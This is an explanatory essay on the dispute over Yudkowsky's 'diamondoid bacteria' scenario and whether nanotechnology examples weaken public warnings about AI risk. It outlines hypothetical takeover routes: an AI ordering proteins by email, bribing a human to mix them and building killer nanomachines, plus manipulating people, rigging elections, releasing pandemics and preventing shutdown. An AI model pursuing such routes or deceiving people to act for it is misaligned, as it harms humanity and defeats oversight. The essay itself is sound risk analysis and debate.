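# The dispute over whether the nanotechnology takeover scenario weakens warnings about AI

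## The nanotechnology scenario and what it was meant to show

For years, Eliezer Yudkowsky has used a story about microscopic machines that copy themselves to illustrate how an artificial intelligence could kill everyone on Earth. Critics, many of whom share his worry about AI, say the story makes the warning easy to laugh off. Defenders say it shows a real possibility that tamer examples hide.

Yudkowsky is an American decision theorist who has worked since 2001 on making advanced AI safe, and many people regard him as a founder of that field. In 2023 he led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By then he had said publicly that he did not expect the technical work to be finished in time, and MIRI had mostly turned to warning the world. A group that has to persuade strangers has more reason than a research group to care whether its examples seem odd.

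The scenario depends on two ideas, superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed kind of manufacturing in which tiny machines build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. Eric Drexler first championed it, and his 1991 thesis describes something like a factory, with belts, gears and manipulator arms, shrunk to the scale of molecules.

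### The story, step by step

The best-known version is in *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities), which Yudkowsky published in 2022. The scenario takes up a few sentences of the second item. In it, a sufficiently capable AI with no wish to spare humanity gets access to the internet. It emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades a person who doesn't know the client is an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a crude molecular-scale factory, which builds the actual nanomachinery.

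The scenario's weapon is what Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". To chemists, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but advocates of molecular nanotechnology use the word for almost any very stiff, strongly bonded material. The "bacteria" are hypothetical machines made of such material, about the size of bacteria, that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They might clump together into miniature rockets or jets and ride the jet stream around the planet. They enter people's bloodstreams, hide there, and strike on a timer, so that everyone dies within the same second.

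Proteins matter only at the start of the scenario, where they let the AI act in the physical world through the internet. Companies already make proteins to order, so the AI needs no robots or laboratory of its own, only an email account, some money and one stranger willing to help. Yudkowsky recalls in *AGI Ruin* that early critics doubted whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He writes that he heard this objection less often after AlphaFold 2, the AI system that predicts protein structures.

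A version from about ten years earlier has the same opening but a different ending. The AI looks for the fastest way to increase its power in the world, solves protein folding, orders its proteins by email, and mixes them into something like an artificial ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins), which it steers with sound. That device makes a second generation of machines, the second makes a third, and the third makes diamondoid nanotechnology. The story stops there because Yudkowsky thought that whatever came next would hardly matter from a human point of view. The 2022 version adds the bacteria, the bloodstreams, the timer and the deaths. Yudkowsky's point in the earlier version was that an AI that can rearrange atoms at will does not have to sell anything to achieve its goals.

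The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" is newer than the idea it describes. Yudkowsky was using the word "diamondoid" on the discussion site LessWrong by about 2007, though not in a story about AI. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal traced the full phrase to a Twitter post of 15 September 2021 and found no match for it on Google Scholar. The physicist guessed that Yudkowsky had coined the phrase to make the machines feel more real, and thought this was unwise.

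### The least a superintelligence could do

Yudkowsky calls the story his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone. He means that a superintelligence could do at least this well, not that it will follow this plan. He explains the reasoning most clearly in *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. He said that an AI no cleverer than he is could find this plan, because he found it, and that a cleverer one might find something better. He compared this to playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Its opponent can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. A beginner who spots one way to lose should assume the program can find others.

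The phrase also carries a claim about technology. Yudkowsky holds that engineers have analysed molecular machines in enough detail to establish a minimum of what such machines could do, and that this minimum is already enough to kill everyone. This second claim is much easier to challenge. If molecular machines turn out to be impractical, the general argument about a stronger opponent loses its worked example but is otherwise unaffected. But if no mind, however clever, could build the machines in the time the story allows, the story does not establish a lower bound on what such an opponent could do.

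In the discussion of titotal's essay, one commenter pointed out that easy nanotechnology is central to the scenario in which everyone dies without warning and the AI takes over unopposed. Without it, an AI that had to work through factories and armies might still win, but people would probably see it coming.

The story illustrates the claim that an AI could reach overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". A plague could do the killing, but it would not give the AI that independence, because computers need electricity, spare parts and replacement chips, and at present people supply all of them. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, from AI Impacts, argues that making the other side lose is not the same as winning, and that a transformative AI (TAI) that killed everyone in something like today's society would probably destroy itself too. Self-copying machines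 that live on air and sunlight and can build more or less anything avoid this problem, because the technology that kills people also replaces their power stations and chip factories. The machines are the strangest part of the story, but they serve this logical purpose, and a listener who hears only about the killing will reasonably wonder why the AI bothers with diamond.

Other machines could fill nanotechnology's role in the scenario. Introducing a later podcast interview, Luisa Rodriguez says the guest expects superintelligent systems to invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months. They would convert car factories, since cars and robots have similar components, much as governments converted civilian industry in wartime. This route would be easier to notice than mixing proteins in a beaker, and it starts from factories that already exist.

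### How far the chemistry had got by 2023

In September 2023, titotal investigated how close anyone had come to building such machines. The relevant field is diamondoid mechanosynthesis, in which a tool would push the reactive parts of molecules into position one by one. In ordinary chemistry, molecules jostle at random in a liquid or gas until they react. A group called the Nanofactory Collaboration, whose main figures were the theorists Freitas and Merkle, began working on mechanosynthesis in the early 2000s. They planned first to demonstrate the basic reaction on diamond, then to assemble complex structures, then to run the process many times in parallel, and finally to build a nanofactory that could build another. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

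One of their calculations shows the difficulty. A tool had to pick up a pair of carbon atoms, set it down on a diamond surface and then move away. A tool that small cannot grip and release its cargo. It has to bond to the cargo and then break the bond at the right moment, which titotal compares to laying bricks with a hand glued to each brick. Lowering the pair onto the surface was easy, since it released about 3 electronvolts of energy. Lifting the tool off again meant overcoming a barrier of about 5 electronvolts. Mechanical force could supply that much, but the carbon pair would end up at a lower energy if it came away with the tool than if it stayed on the surface. In simulation, a tip containing germanium failed to leave its cargo four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper reported a better simulation in which the germanium tip always worked; titotal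 found this hard to believe but admitted not knowing enough about the method to judge it. The calculations also showed that two loaded tips would tend to fuse if they met, which would be a problem for a factory that needs vast numbers of them.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who first encountered the project as a critic, led the only team in the collaboration that did experiments. His group began in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got a few images of the surface that were too poorly resolved to show whether an atom had landed where it should. The group then moved to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and used a probe tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have petered out in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

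When titotal asked about the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, Moriarty replied that science was "a long, long, loooong way" from it. He pointed out that IBM researchers had used probes to spell out the company's name in xenon atoms 33 years earlier, but nobody had yet used such probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, machines of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years off, if they were possible at all. The essay also quotes a 1999 forecast by Yudkowsky that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

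The 60 years are a guess about human scientists working at the pace of 2023, whereas in the scenario an AI does the research. Titotal considered what AI might add, but only over the next decade or so and assuming that AI systems would not rapidly build ever better AI systems. Even with AI's help, experiments looked like the bottleneck. Good simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer, and somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time. A fully automated laboratory might help, but it would have to be built without molecular machines, which the AI would not yet have invented.

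The main reply came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who argued that what matters is whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years. If they needed ten years, they would probably have better ways of taking over. The commenter gave about an 80% chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is physically possible, and 95% for one made of any material. A galactic empire of superintelligences would surely manage it in a million years, the commenter thought, so the only remaining question was how much insight, computing and experiment the job requires, and whether a million superintelligences on Earth could supply it. The commenter guessed about 50% for some very powerful nanofactory and about 5% for one made of diamondoid, because the best material in theory probably takes far more work than one that is merely good enough.

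Titotal put the chance for diamondoid somewhere between 0 and 10%, but was over 95% sure that something self-replicating and more impressive than a bacterium could exist in other materials, with no idea how much more impressive. The two disagreed mainly about the laboratory work. Titotal argued that if the AI hired people to do the experiments, the work would go at human speed, and that if it wanted to do without them, people would first have to build an automated laboratory. The commenter thought that humans would do only the physical work, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two. Titotal also doubted that a million superintelligences would exist any time soon, or would cooperate if they did.

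The commenter acknowledged that no model supported these numbers. They defended the general idea but gave the diamondoid version only one chance in twenty, so that detail was far less secure than the general claim. Yudkowsky said in the same thread that he had mostly replaced "diamondoid" with "covalently bonded". The commenter also did not insist that nanotechnology would come before the takeover, and titotal replied that if it comes afterwards, it has no bearing on whether an AI could use it to defeat humanity, which is what the story was supposed to illustrate.

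### What the public heard in 2023

Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* for people who already knew the field, and in its preamble he tells newcomers to look for a different introduction. He reached a wider audience on the podcast Bankless, where he told nearly the whole story in a few sentences in an episode released on 20 February 2023. In that version, the AI emails instructions, and a hapless human mixes what arrives in the post. This produces an artificial ribosome that builds with diamondoid, the ribosome makes diamondoid bacteria, and a couple of days later everyone dies in the same second.

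The hosts did not laugh or ask whether the bacteria were possible. Ryan Sean Adams said he had a million questions and passed to his co-host, David Hoffman, who remarked that they had raced through a lot of concepts and asked how close anyone was to an AI that could do such things. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams warned listeners to expect an existential crisis and said he wanted to refute some of what he had heard but did not know enough to disagree. This is some evidence against the view that the phrase makes people stop listening, but it is weak because Hoffman described the show's audience as largely futurists, who are presumably used to strange technology.

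Five weeks later, Yudkowsky (2023) reached a much larger audience with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an op-ed that TIME published on 29 March. He described the route to takeover in one sentence, writing that laboratories will produce proteins from emailed DNA sequences, which would let an AI confined to the internet "build artificial life forms or bootstrap straight to postbiological molecular manufacturing". The op-ed does not mention "diamondoid bacteria", the bloodstreams or the timer. He instead conveyed the imbalance of power through comparisons, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish or the 11th century trying to fight the 21st.

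Most of the op-ed is about policy. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, backed if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centres, and this was the part he defended in notes over the next two days. The op-ed refers to "postbiological molecular manufacturing" rather than "diamondoid bacteria", so the latter phrase cannot have put off readers of TIME. The phrase he did use may not have been any clearer to them, because he did not explain it and a reader who had never heard of Drexler would have struggled to picture anything.

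The day after the op-ed appeared, Yudkowsky recorded a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and it was Patel who brought up nanotechnology. Early on, Yudkowsky said his friends had told him that people outside the tech industry were quite open to not building powerful AI. This surprised Patel, who would have expected the "weirdos" of Silicon Valley to be more open than ordinary people to the idea of an AI making nanomachines that take over.

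More than two and a half hours in, Patel returned to the subject to explain why he distrusted long chains of reasoning with wild conclusions. He imagined someone who had read Drexler and argued that self-copying machines were 99% certain to turn the world into goo. Patel had no detailed rebuttal but still would not have believed it. Yudkowsky replied that life had already done something similar to the planet. He added that Patel's comparison would probably carry more weight with someone who did not already expect nanosystems, "albeit intelligently controlled ones", to take things apart. Patel was well informed and had come to listen, yet he still chose molecular machines as his example of a conclusion too wild to accept on argument alone.

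## Whether a doubtful detail discredits the whole warning

Patel distrusted long chains of reasoning in general, and nanotechnology was only his example. Other critics think the example itself does damage. Their objection is about credibility rather than chemistry, and it has three premises:

1. Many listeners, especially scientists, doubt that molecular nanotechnology is practical.
2. Their doubt spreads to the speaker, and then to the main claim that a superintelligence could take over the world.
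3. The main claim does not need nanotechnology.

If all three are true, a speaker who tells the story loses part of the audience over something the argument could do without.

### A materials scientist's complaint

Leplen's LessWrong post *For FAI* (2013) is an early and full statement of the objection. "FAI" stood for friendly AI, a common term on the site for AI that would be good for humanity. Leplen, who was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science, accepted that a smarter-than-human AI would be very hard to control and could be enormously good or bad for everyone. But phrases such as "cracks protein folding" skipped so much physics that they set off "every crackpot alarm I have", and leplen was nervous about sharing the literature with colleagues.

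Leplen compared building the machines to assembling lego structures by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. The post did not call them impossible, but it doubted that intelligence alone could overcome the difficulty. Leplen therefore thought nanotechnology less likely than superhuman AI, and objected that writers who brought it in were supporting a fairly believable claim with a less believable one. Leplen suspected they added it to make the future feel concrete, which is the usual reason people add a burdensome detail, one that makes a story more vivid but less probable. Leplen thought this detail did not even make the story sound more plausible to anyone who did not already believe in nanotechnology.

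Leplen also thought an AI could take over by "less magical means". It could manipulate people, rig elections, make friends and kill its enemies. In Leplen's view, it would need to be only a little cleverer and more motivated than a typical human leader.

Leplen also had some goodwill from reading the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, before meeting the argument that smart computers would lead to nanobots. Without that goodwill, leplen would have dismissed the whole movement as "soft science fiction" and would have been very hard to win back. This is one person's guess about their own reaction, and leplen allowed that perhaps nobody else felt the same way. Still, physicists were among the people the movement hoped to attract.

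Some replies suggested that leplen's view was not unusual. One commenter wrote that chemists very commonly find such machines preposterous, and that even those who trusted Drexler's calculations about the finished structures would see no way to assemble them. Leplen added that nobody brought up molecular nanotechnology in materials science seminars or won grants for it, and that Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, strongly disagreed with Drexler. Another commenter pointed out that a 2006 report by the US National Academy of Sciences had neither treated Smalley's criticism as decisive nor endorsed Drexler.

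### Truth and publicity

Yudkowsky replied by pointing to *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book on nanotechnology, which he said contained "lots and lots of physics". Leplen answered that even if Yudkowsky considered the matter settled, his audience did not. He thought it better to start from what people already accepted than to ask them to suspend disbelief about something incidental to the main argument.

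Several commenters thought this was evasive. Leplen had accused people of glossing over the physics, but when Yudkowsky named a book full of physics, leplen changed the subject to publicity. Yudkowsky wanted leplen to withdraw the original complaint before discussing publicity. Leplen replied that the post's title had asked whether nanotechnology was "putting our best foot forward", not whether it was real. Leplen added that if the idea was controversial even on LessWrong, where most people were sympathetic to such ideas, it would presumably be received worse elsewhere.

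The commenters had a point, since a post that begins with crackpots is bound to start an argument about physics. But leplen had the better case about public speaking, which was that a true statement can lose an audience that has no way to tell it is true. The example came from quantum mechanics. Physicists had known for about fifty years, from the Hohenberg–Kohn theorems, that they could determine the lowest energy of a system of atoms exactly without knowing its wave function, the full quantum description of the system. Readers who saw this stated without explanation could not check it without a great deal of work, and some would stop reading.

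*Nanosystems* also supported less of the story than Yudkowsky's reply implied. A commenter who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology between about 1997 and 2003 thought Drexler had the physics right. But Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build the machines went well beyond Drexler's, so a listener could accept Drexler's physics and still doubt the takeover scenario.

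Much of the thread then turned to engineering. One exchange was about the version in which the AI steers its first device with sound. A commenter calculated that audible sound in water has a wavelength of at least about 7 centimetres, vastly larger than the device, and another replied that a small microphone can pick up a long wave. None of this bore on whether AI was dangerous. Leplen regretted that a discussion about how to present friendly AI had become one about whether nanotechnology was possible. Even when the example drives nobody away, it uses up the time and attention of people willing to listen.

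### Whether the warning needs the detail

One commenter attacked leplen's alternative as "extremely human-parochial". The commenter argued that humans specialize in manipulating other humans, so they naturally see politics as an easier route to power than building machines, whereas most possible AIs would care about people only as raw material. Leplen replied that an AI need not want to rule anyone. People control most of the world's resources, so a "young" AI might find it easiest to get those resources through people, whatever it planned to do later. Leplen also had no objection to the idea of an army of ordinary-sized robots. Someone else pointed out that an AI would at least have to stop people from switching it off.

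Even if the charge is right, it shows only that an AI is unlikely to take over by rigging elections. It does not show that an AI would need nanotechnology. The claim that an AI could somehow take over does not depend on nanotechnology, although the scenario in which everyone dies without warning depends heavily on it.

One commenter offered a different defence, that nanotechnology makes a good teaching example. Some people assume that a computer would never kill everyone because it can do nothing without human help. The commenter said the story gives such people "an obvious intuitive path to the apocalypse" and makes them rethink the assumption, even if the machines later prove impossible. Others objected that a story about the Devil would serve equally well, and that a speaker who uses a bad argument loses credibility when somebody refutes it. The commenter replied that nobody could refute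 this one, because a critic could only say that the technology might not work, and the speaker could then ask whether the critic would bet the human species on that. This reply might win a casual argument, but a physicist would probably be suspicious of an example that nothing could count against. The commenter was confident that the story helped with most audiences but gave no evidence.

A few days later, another commenter warned that the thread was mixing advocacy with truth-seeking. In the commenter's view, Leplen's discomfort helped show how strangers might react but was almost no evidence of whether nanomachines would work. The commenter argued that if the danger were real, campaigners could leave nanotechnology out without doing harm as long as the right safety measures were the same with or without it. Otherwise, people who had heard only the milder argument might oppose the measures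 they needed.

This is the best reason in the thread for telling the story even when it puts people off. It is less clear how far it applies to Yudkowsky. The worldwide halt to large training runs that he proposed in 2023 would be the same whatever weapon an AI used. But nanotechnology is part of his case that there might be no time to react, and someone who expects a slow and visible takeover may think there will be time and see no need for a halt now.

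### How a small detail can cost a lot of trust

Another reply to leplen was that nanotechnology was only one of perhaps a dozen technologies an AI could use, so at least one would probably work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has three independent routes to takeover. Nanotechnology has a 5% chance of success, and the other two have chances of 20% and 30%. The chance that all three fail is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 53%, so the chance that at least one works is about 47%. Without nanotechnology, it is 44%. Real routes are not independent, since an AI too weak for one may be too weak for the others. But however the routes are related, removing a 5% route cannot lower the total by more than five percentage points.

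Mentioning nanotechnology can lower a listener's trust in the speaker by much more than the three points it added to the argument. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listener gives a speaker a 50% chance of being reliable, and thinks that 10% of reliable speakers and 40% of unreliable ones would say something like "diamondoid bacteria will kill us all". Out of 100 such speakers, 5 of the 50 reliable ones and 20 of the 50 unreliable ones would say it. Only 5 of the 25 who say it are reliable, so the listener's trust falls from 50% to 20%.

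A listener who starts out 90% sure that the speaker is reliable ends up about 69% sure, which fits leplen's account of having been saved by the Sequences. Someone who thinks reliable people say such things as often as cranks do has no reason to lower their trust. Many of the futurists who listen to Bankless may think this.

The lost trust matters more when the listener relies more on the speaker. Someone who can judge the argument themselves can ignore the bacteria. But people who don't know the field usually have to take a good deal on trust, and they are the ones it is most important for a public warning to reach.

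The numbers show how doubt could spread but don't measure how often it does. In one online discussion about nanotechnology, a commenter recalled several social media posts by people who rejected the case for AI risk, and for whom Yudkowsky's "crazy leaps of faith about nanotech" were a key reason. This account is second-hand, but it matches what the objection predicts.

### Objections to the phrase and the images

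Ten years after leplen's post, titotal raised a problem that readers could notice without knowing any physics. "Diamondoid bacteria" sounds scientific enough that many people would assume a nanotechnology expert had coined it. If they look it up and find only Yudkowsky and people quoting him, they will conclude that he is making things up. Advocates also use the word "diamondoid" far more loosely than chemists do, and titotal warned that anyone with a dictionary could use this against the advocates. Another commenter pointed out in Yudkowsky's defence that he had invented only the name, and that the ideas came from other people. This is fair, but someone who searches for the name will not easily find those people.

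Titotal did not think "covalently bonded" was an improvement. Bacteria are full of covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, so the phrase does not distinguish the machines from bacteria. Titotal much preferred another commenter's suggestion, "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", which is vague but is not presented as a technical term.

Titotal also quoted Émile Torres, who had called diamondoid bacteria "patently ridiculous" and given them as a reason to dismiss AI risk. Torres is a philosopher who spent about a decade promoting longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, before turning against it. Torres's Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023) makes the objection at length, though without that phrase. It quotes three scenarios: Nick Bostrom's nanofactories producing nerve gas or mosquito-like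 robots, Yudkowsky's imagined virus that makes people open to mind control, and the diamondoid bacteria. Torres then asks whether any of it makes sense or sounds like "utter madness".

This objection was to the takeover routes themselves, and Torres gave it as a major reason for no longer accepting arguments that had once seemed "somewhat convincing". Leaving out nanotechnology would not have answered it. Torres also considered the reply that a superintelligence would find some method humans cannot foresee, which is close to Yudkowsky's comparison with Stockfish. If the AI can do what amounts to magic, Torres argued, then anything might happen, including nothing bad. Nor did Torres accept that even a tiny chance of extinction should worry people, since the same reasoning could persuade someone never to sneeze again in case it blew up the universe. A speaker who leaves out every route to avoid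 sounding mad would therefore seem to this critic to be appealing to magic, a problem that leplen did not discuss. The speaker may need to give some example, even if the argument does not logically require one.

Two years later, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), Torres opened an attack on Yudkowsky's authority with Yudkowsky's failed predictions, including the old forecast about nanotechnology. Torres treated doubt about the technology as a reason to distrust Yudkowsky himself, but also had plenty of other reasons to distrust him.

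The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a different reaction in a May 2023 essay. He already took AI risk seriously and worked on it. But while he pictured flames and charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, for AI he pictured "um … nano-bots?", which he was not good at imagining. He asked a colleague for help, and the colleague suggested "whirling knives". Carlsmith listed diamondoid bacteria among the images that gave the subject an air of "unreality".

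Carlsmith was convinced by the arguments and was not objecting to nanotechnology, the airstrikes or the certainty of doom, but he did not feel afraid. He came to think that his gut was a poor guide. Young men going to war may know that the trenches will be horrible without really expecting it, and their lack of dread is not evidence that the war will be pleasant. Carlsmith's gut feeling finally changed when he used the latest language models, not because he heard a better story about how an AI might kill him. His account suggests that the images can fail even with a listener who trusts the speaker, because they do not make the danger feel real.

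### What the press and politicians noticed

The TIME op-ed mentioned nanotechnology in half a sentence, and press coverage of the op-ed hardly discussed it. The coverage therefore shows which parts of Yudkowsky's warning people found hard to accept when nanotechnology was barely mentioned, but not how the public would have reacted to the full nanotechnology scenario.

The day after the op-ed appeared, Fox's Peter Doocy brought it up at a White House press briefing. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), identifies him only as Peter; Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* (2023) gives his full name. Doocy said that an expert from MIRI was predicting that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. People laughed, including Jean-Pierre.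 "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre said that the administration had a comprehensive process in place. After more laughter, another reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic" and asked about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist detained in Russia.

Nobody in the exchange mentioned nanotechnology or airstrikes. Some of the laughter was about Doocy's delivery, which Jean-Pierre called "quite something", but the prediction that everyone would die was enough to make the subject a joke. This counts against the idea that the warning would sound sensible without the nanotechnology. People who use the absurdity heuristic, which means rejecting a claim because it sounds strange, can reject the main claim as easily as the example.

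Other critics focused on Yudkowsky's certainty. *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, a reply in Skeptic magazine, quoted his statement that human extinction was "the obvious thing that would happen" and questioned how obvious it was. Under the LessWrong copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter said that everything depended on probability. In the commenter's view, nearly everyone would agree that Yudkowsky's proposals were "deranged" if the risk was about 1%, and everyone would want to ban the machines if it was above 50%.

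The airstrikes drew separate objections. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* (2023), Torres accused Yudkowsky of being willing to risk a nuclear war that could kill billions, and did not mention nanotechnology. Some people who were frightened of AI themselves also thought bombing another country's data centres would be suicidal. A more believable takeover route might have made these readers more worried about AI, but it would not have made the airstrikes less alarming.

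The historian Niall Ferguson took the warning seriously in a Bloomberg column, which also ran as BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023). He quoted several of Yudkowsky's critics, but none of the quoted remarks concerned nanotechnology. Matt Parlmer, who founded a machine-tool company, wrote that "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, was not coming, and that a shutdown would deprive sick people of medical breakthroughs. Nicholas Thompson, who ran the Atlantic, thought the risks overstated and described using AI to make a children's book for his son. The economist Tyler Cowen asked whether Chinese companies would pause if American ones did.

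Ferguson's own doubts were about the remedy. He thought a complete freeze on AI research had about as much chance as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear research under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. When he described how an AI might attack, the strangest part of Yudkowsky's op-ed, he kept the words about building "artificial life forms" but left out the molecular manufacturing that followed. He explained that this would in effect be biological warfare, a danger his readers already knew.

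## Whether clearer wording or simpler takeover routes would serve better

Critics who thought the nanotechnology scenario was driving away Yudkowsky's listeners suggested that he describe the same machines in words that don't alarm scientists, or have the AI win in some other way. Both ideas came up in long online discussions in December 2023, mostly among people who shared his worry about AI, and he answered many of the suggestions himself.

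### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

By then Yudkowsky had mostly replaced "diamondoid" with "covalently bonded". He complained that the old word made people "panic" because nobody knows how to build diamond's carbon lattice mechanically. He had already used similar wording when answering questions after a TED talk, where he contrasted "covalently bonded equivalents of biology" with ordinary proteins, which he said are held together by static cling.

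Titotal had objected in September that bacteria are full of covalent bonds, and now wrote an essay on the point. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Covalent bonds hold each amino acid together and join it to the next. The chain folds, and mostly weaker forces keep it in shape, though some proteins also have covalent links between their folds. Breaking covalent bonds typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole (a standard measure of bond strength). Hydrogen bonds, which pin one stretch of a folded protein to another, take about 10, and the van der Waals forces that Yudkowsky likened to static cling take about 4 or less.

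Someone who takes "covalently bonded bacteria" literally will wrongly conclude that ordinary living things have no covalent bonds. The new phrase is also as hard to look up as the old one. In *titotal's Quick takes* (2023), a thread of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the physicist reported spending a very long time investigating Drexler's kind of nanotechnology without ever coming across such a phrase.

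Titotal worried most about which listeners would stay. People who know some chemistry, or who check what they hear, would decide the speaker was talking nonsense and leave, while people who believe anything that sounds scientific would join. Titotal called this a "gullibility filter". If Titotal is right, the scenario would lose listeners, as leplen had worried, and the filtering would also make the movement worse at noticing its own mistakes.

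It is hard to say who the new phrase would help. Listeners who don't know what a covalent bond is will learn nothing from it, and those who do know will probably remember that cells also contain covalent bonds.

### The case for static cling

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant that a material fails at its weakest link, not that proteins contain no covalent bonds. Steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. Flesh contains many strong bonds, but in his view a diamond blade cuts skin by breaking the weaker ones.

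He also thought his critics overestimated what the audience knew. He believed many people assume that living things are soft because they are alive, as though the universe were a game in which anything able to heal and reproduce had to be weaker in return. Static cling gives them a mechanical reason for the softness, so they can imagine something that moves, reproduces and repairs itself but is as strong as diamond. He would then explain why evolution never built such a thing. Evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, so it struggles to reach designs whose parts are worthless until all of them are in place.

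A protein engineer called the analogy "obviously incorrect as a matter of fact" but also "pretty good" at conveying something people often miss about proteins. The engineer thought Yudkowsky was imagining a protein-like molecule whose shape depended on covalent bonds, and expected it to work over a much wider range of temperatures. If forced to name one thing that holds a protein in shape, the engineer would have chosen the way some of its parts avoid water and others attract it. Yudkowsky replied that people know this effect from oil collecting on water, which doesn't feel like anything being held together. That is a reasonable point about teaching, since the most important force may not be the easiest to picture.

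A commenter with a chemistry degree was less forgiving, and agreed with titotal that Yudkowsky had most likely misunderstood how bonds work in biology. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, countered that people with doctoral-level chemistry had understood what Yudkowsky meant perfectly well, so titotal was wrong to claim that anyone with a scientific background would dismiss it. Titotal conceded having overstated this but still thought that many experts would be put off. Titotal argued that commenters on these sites were unusually likely to be Yudkowsky's fans and to give him the benefit of the doubt, unlike a random person watching a TED talk. This seems right, because a chemist who had dismissed Yudkowsky years earlier would not have been in the thread.

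Habryka also argued that the disputed sentence is true or false depending on scale. Covalent bonds hold a single protein together, but weaker forces hold separate proteins together. Titotal had no objection as long as the speaker made clear which scale was meant or the audience already knew, but Yudkowsky's TED audience had no way of knowing.

### Trouble with diamond

The comparison with diamond had a different problem. A commenter pointed out that strength and toughness are separate properties. A strong material can bear a heavy steady load, and a tough one can absorb a lot of energy before it breaks. Diamond is stronger than bone, but it is brittle, and bone is tougher. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't expected this and said that, if true, it would change his sense of which metaphors were valid. Another commenter found toughness figures of about 2 for common natural diamond and between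 2 and 4 for bone, although some specially designed diamond reaches about 27.

A physicist who also writes science fiction thought that the best designed material would be a composite, with layers arranged to stop cracks from spreading. In this view, it would beat anything in biology, but by a factor of less than ten, far less than the difference in strength between covalent bonds and van der Waals forces. For a lay audience, the physicist suggested saying that much of the body is held together by the same weakish bonds as ice.

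The pseudonymous writer bhauth also disputed the claim about evolution in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a point-by-point reply. Yudkowsky had suggested that animals might lack diamond bones only because the right mutations never occurred. Bhauth replied that growing diamond requires highly reactive intermediate molecules, which enzymes cannot stabilise, whereas the ingredients of bone dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. Living things had often evolved strong materials where they needed them, such as spider silk, which can bear more tension than the same volume of steel.

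One commenter under bhauth's reply wondered why physical strength mattered so much. The commenter suggested that tiny machines could get a forest's energy by eating the trees from the ground, and that a solar collector lying flat would then work as well as one on a tall diamond stalk. Another thought the subject was a distraction from Yudkowsky's real claim, that machines designed by a superintelligence could do far more than biology can. If that is right, the strength of materials was a poor first lesson for newcomers, because specialists could correct him on it and the danger may not depend much on it.

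### What a simplification may leave out

Yudkowsky did drop one of his phrasings, in which biology "sticks to" ionic bonds and static cling. He doubted that titotal could write something accurate that also worked for a general audience, though he added that he wasn't necessarily succeeding either. Titotal then managed it in two sentences, explaining that proteins are long chains whose folds are held in place by a variety of forces, some of them weak, whereas machines of Drexler's kind could be dense crystals with "strictly covalent bonds and no weak links".

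This wording is hardly longer than Yudkowsky's earlier wording, and the word "strictly" corrects most of the error. Titotal even accepted one of his old sentences, which described proteins as held together by forces much weaker than covalent bonds, and would not have written the essay over that alone. Titotal objected to the sentences saying that proteins have weak forces "instead of" or "rather than" covalent bonds.

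A short talk can leave out hydrogen bonds, because a chemist can fill in the omission and other listeners won't miss it. But a chemist who hears something false has to decide whether the speaker was simplifying or didn't know, and one who doesn't know the speaker has little reason to assume it was a simplification. By this standard, a speaker can use the static cling comparison if they say that it describes the weakest joints, but can't use "covalently bonded bacteria" because it is false.

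titotal supplied better wording that would have prevented a mistake, but still didn't think the machines would work in practice. A listener with the same doubt needs a different example.

### Pandemics and the problem of survival

Leplen asked for more ordinary takeover routes in 2013. Oliver Sourbut, a commenter in the 2023 discussion, had tried one. When he mentioned an AI that rapidly developed new viruses capable of causing pandemics, he found that people took him seriously and seemed to change their priorities. He thought the prospect of ten pandemics a month would probably get the point across without the speaker going much beyond existing biology or mentioning the hardness of materials.

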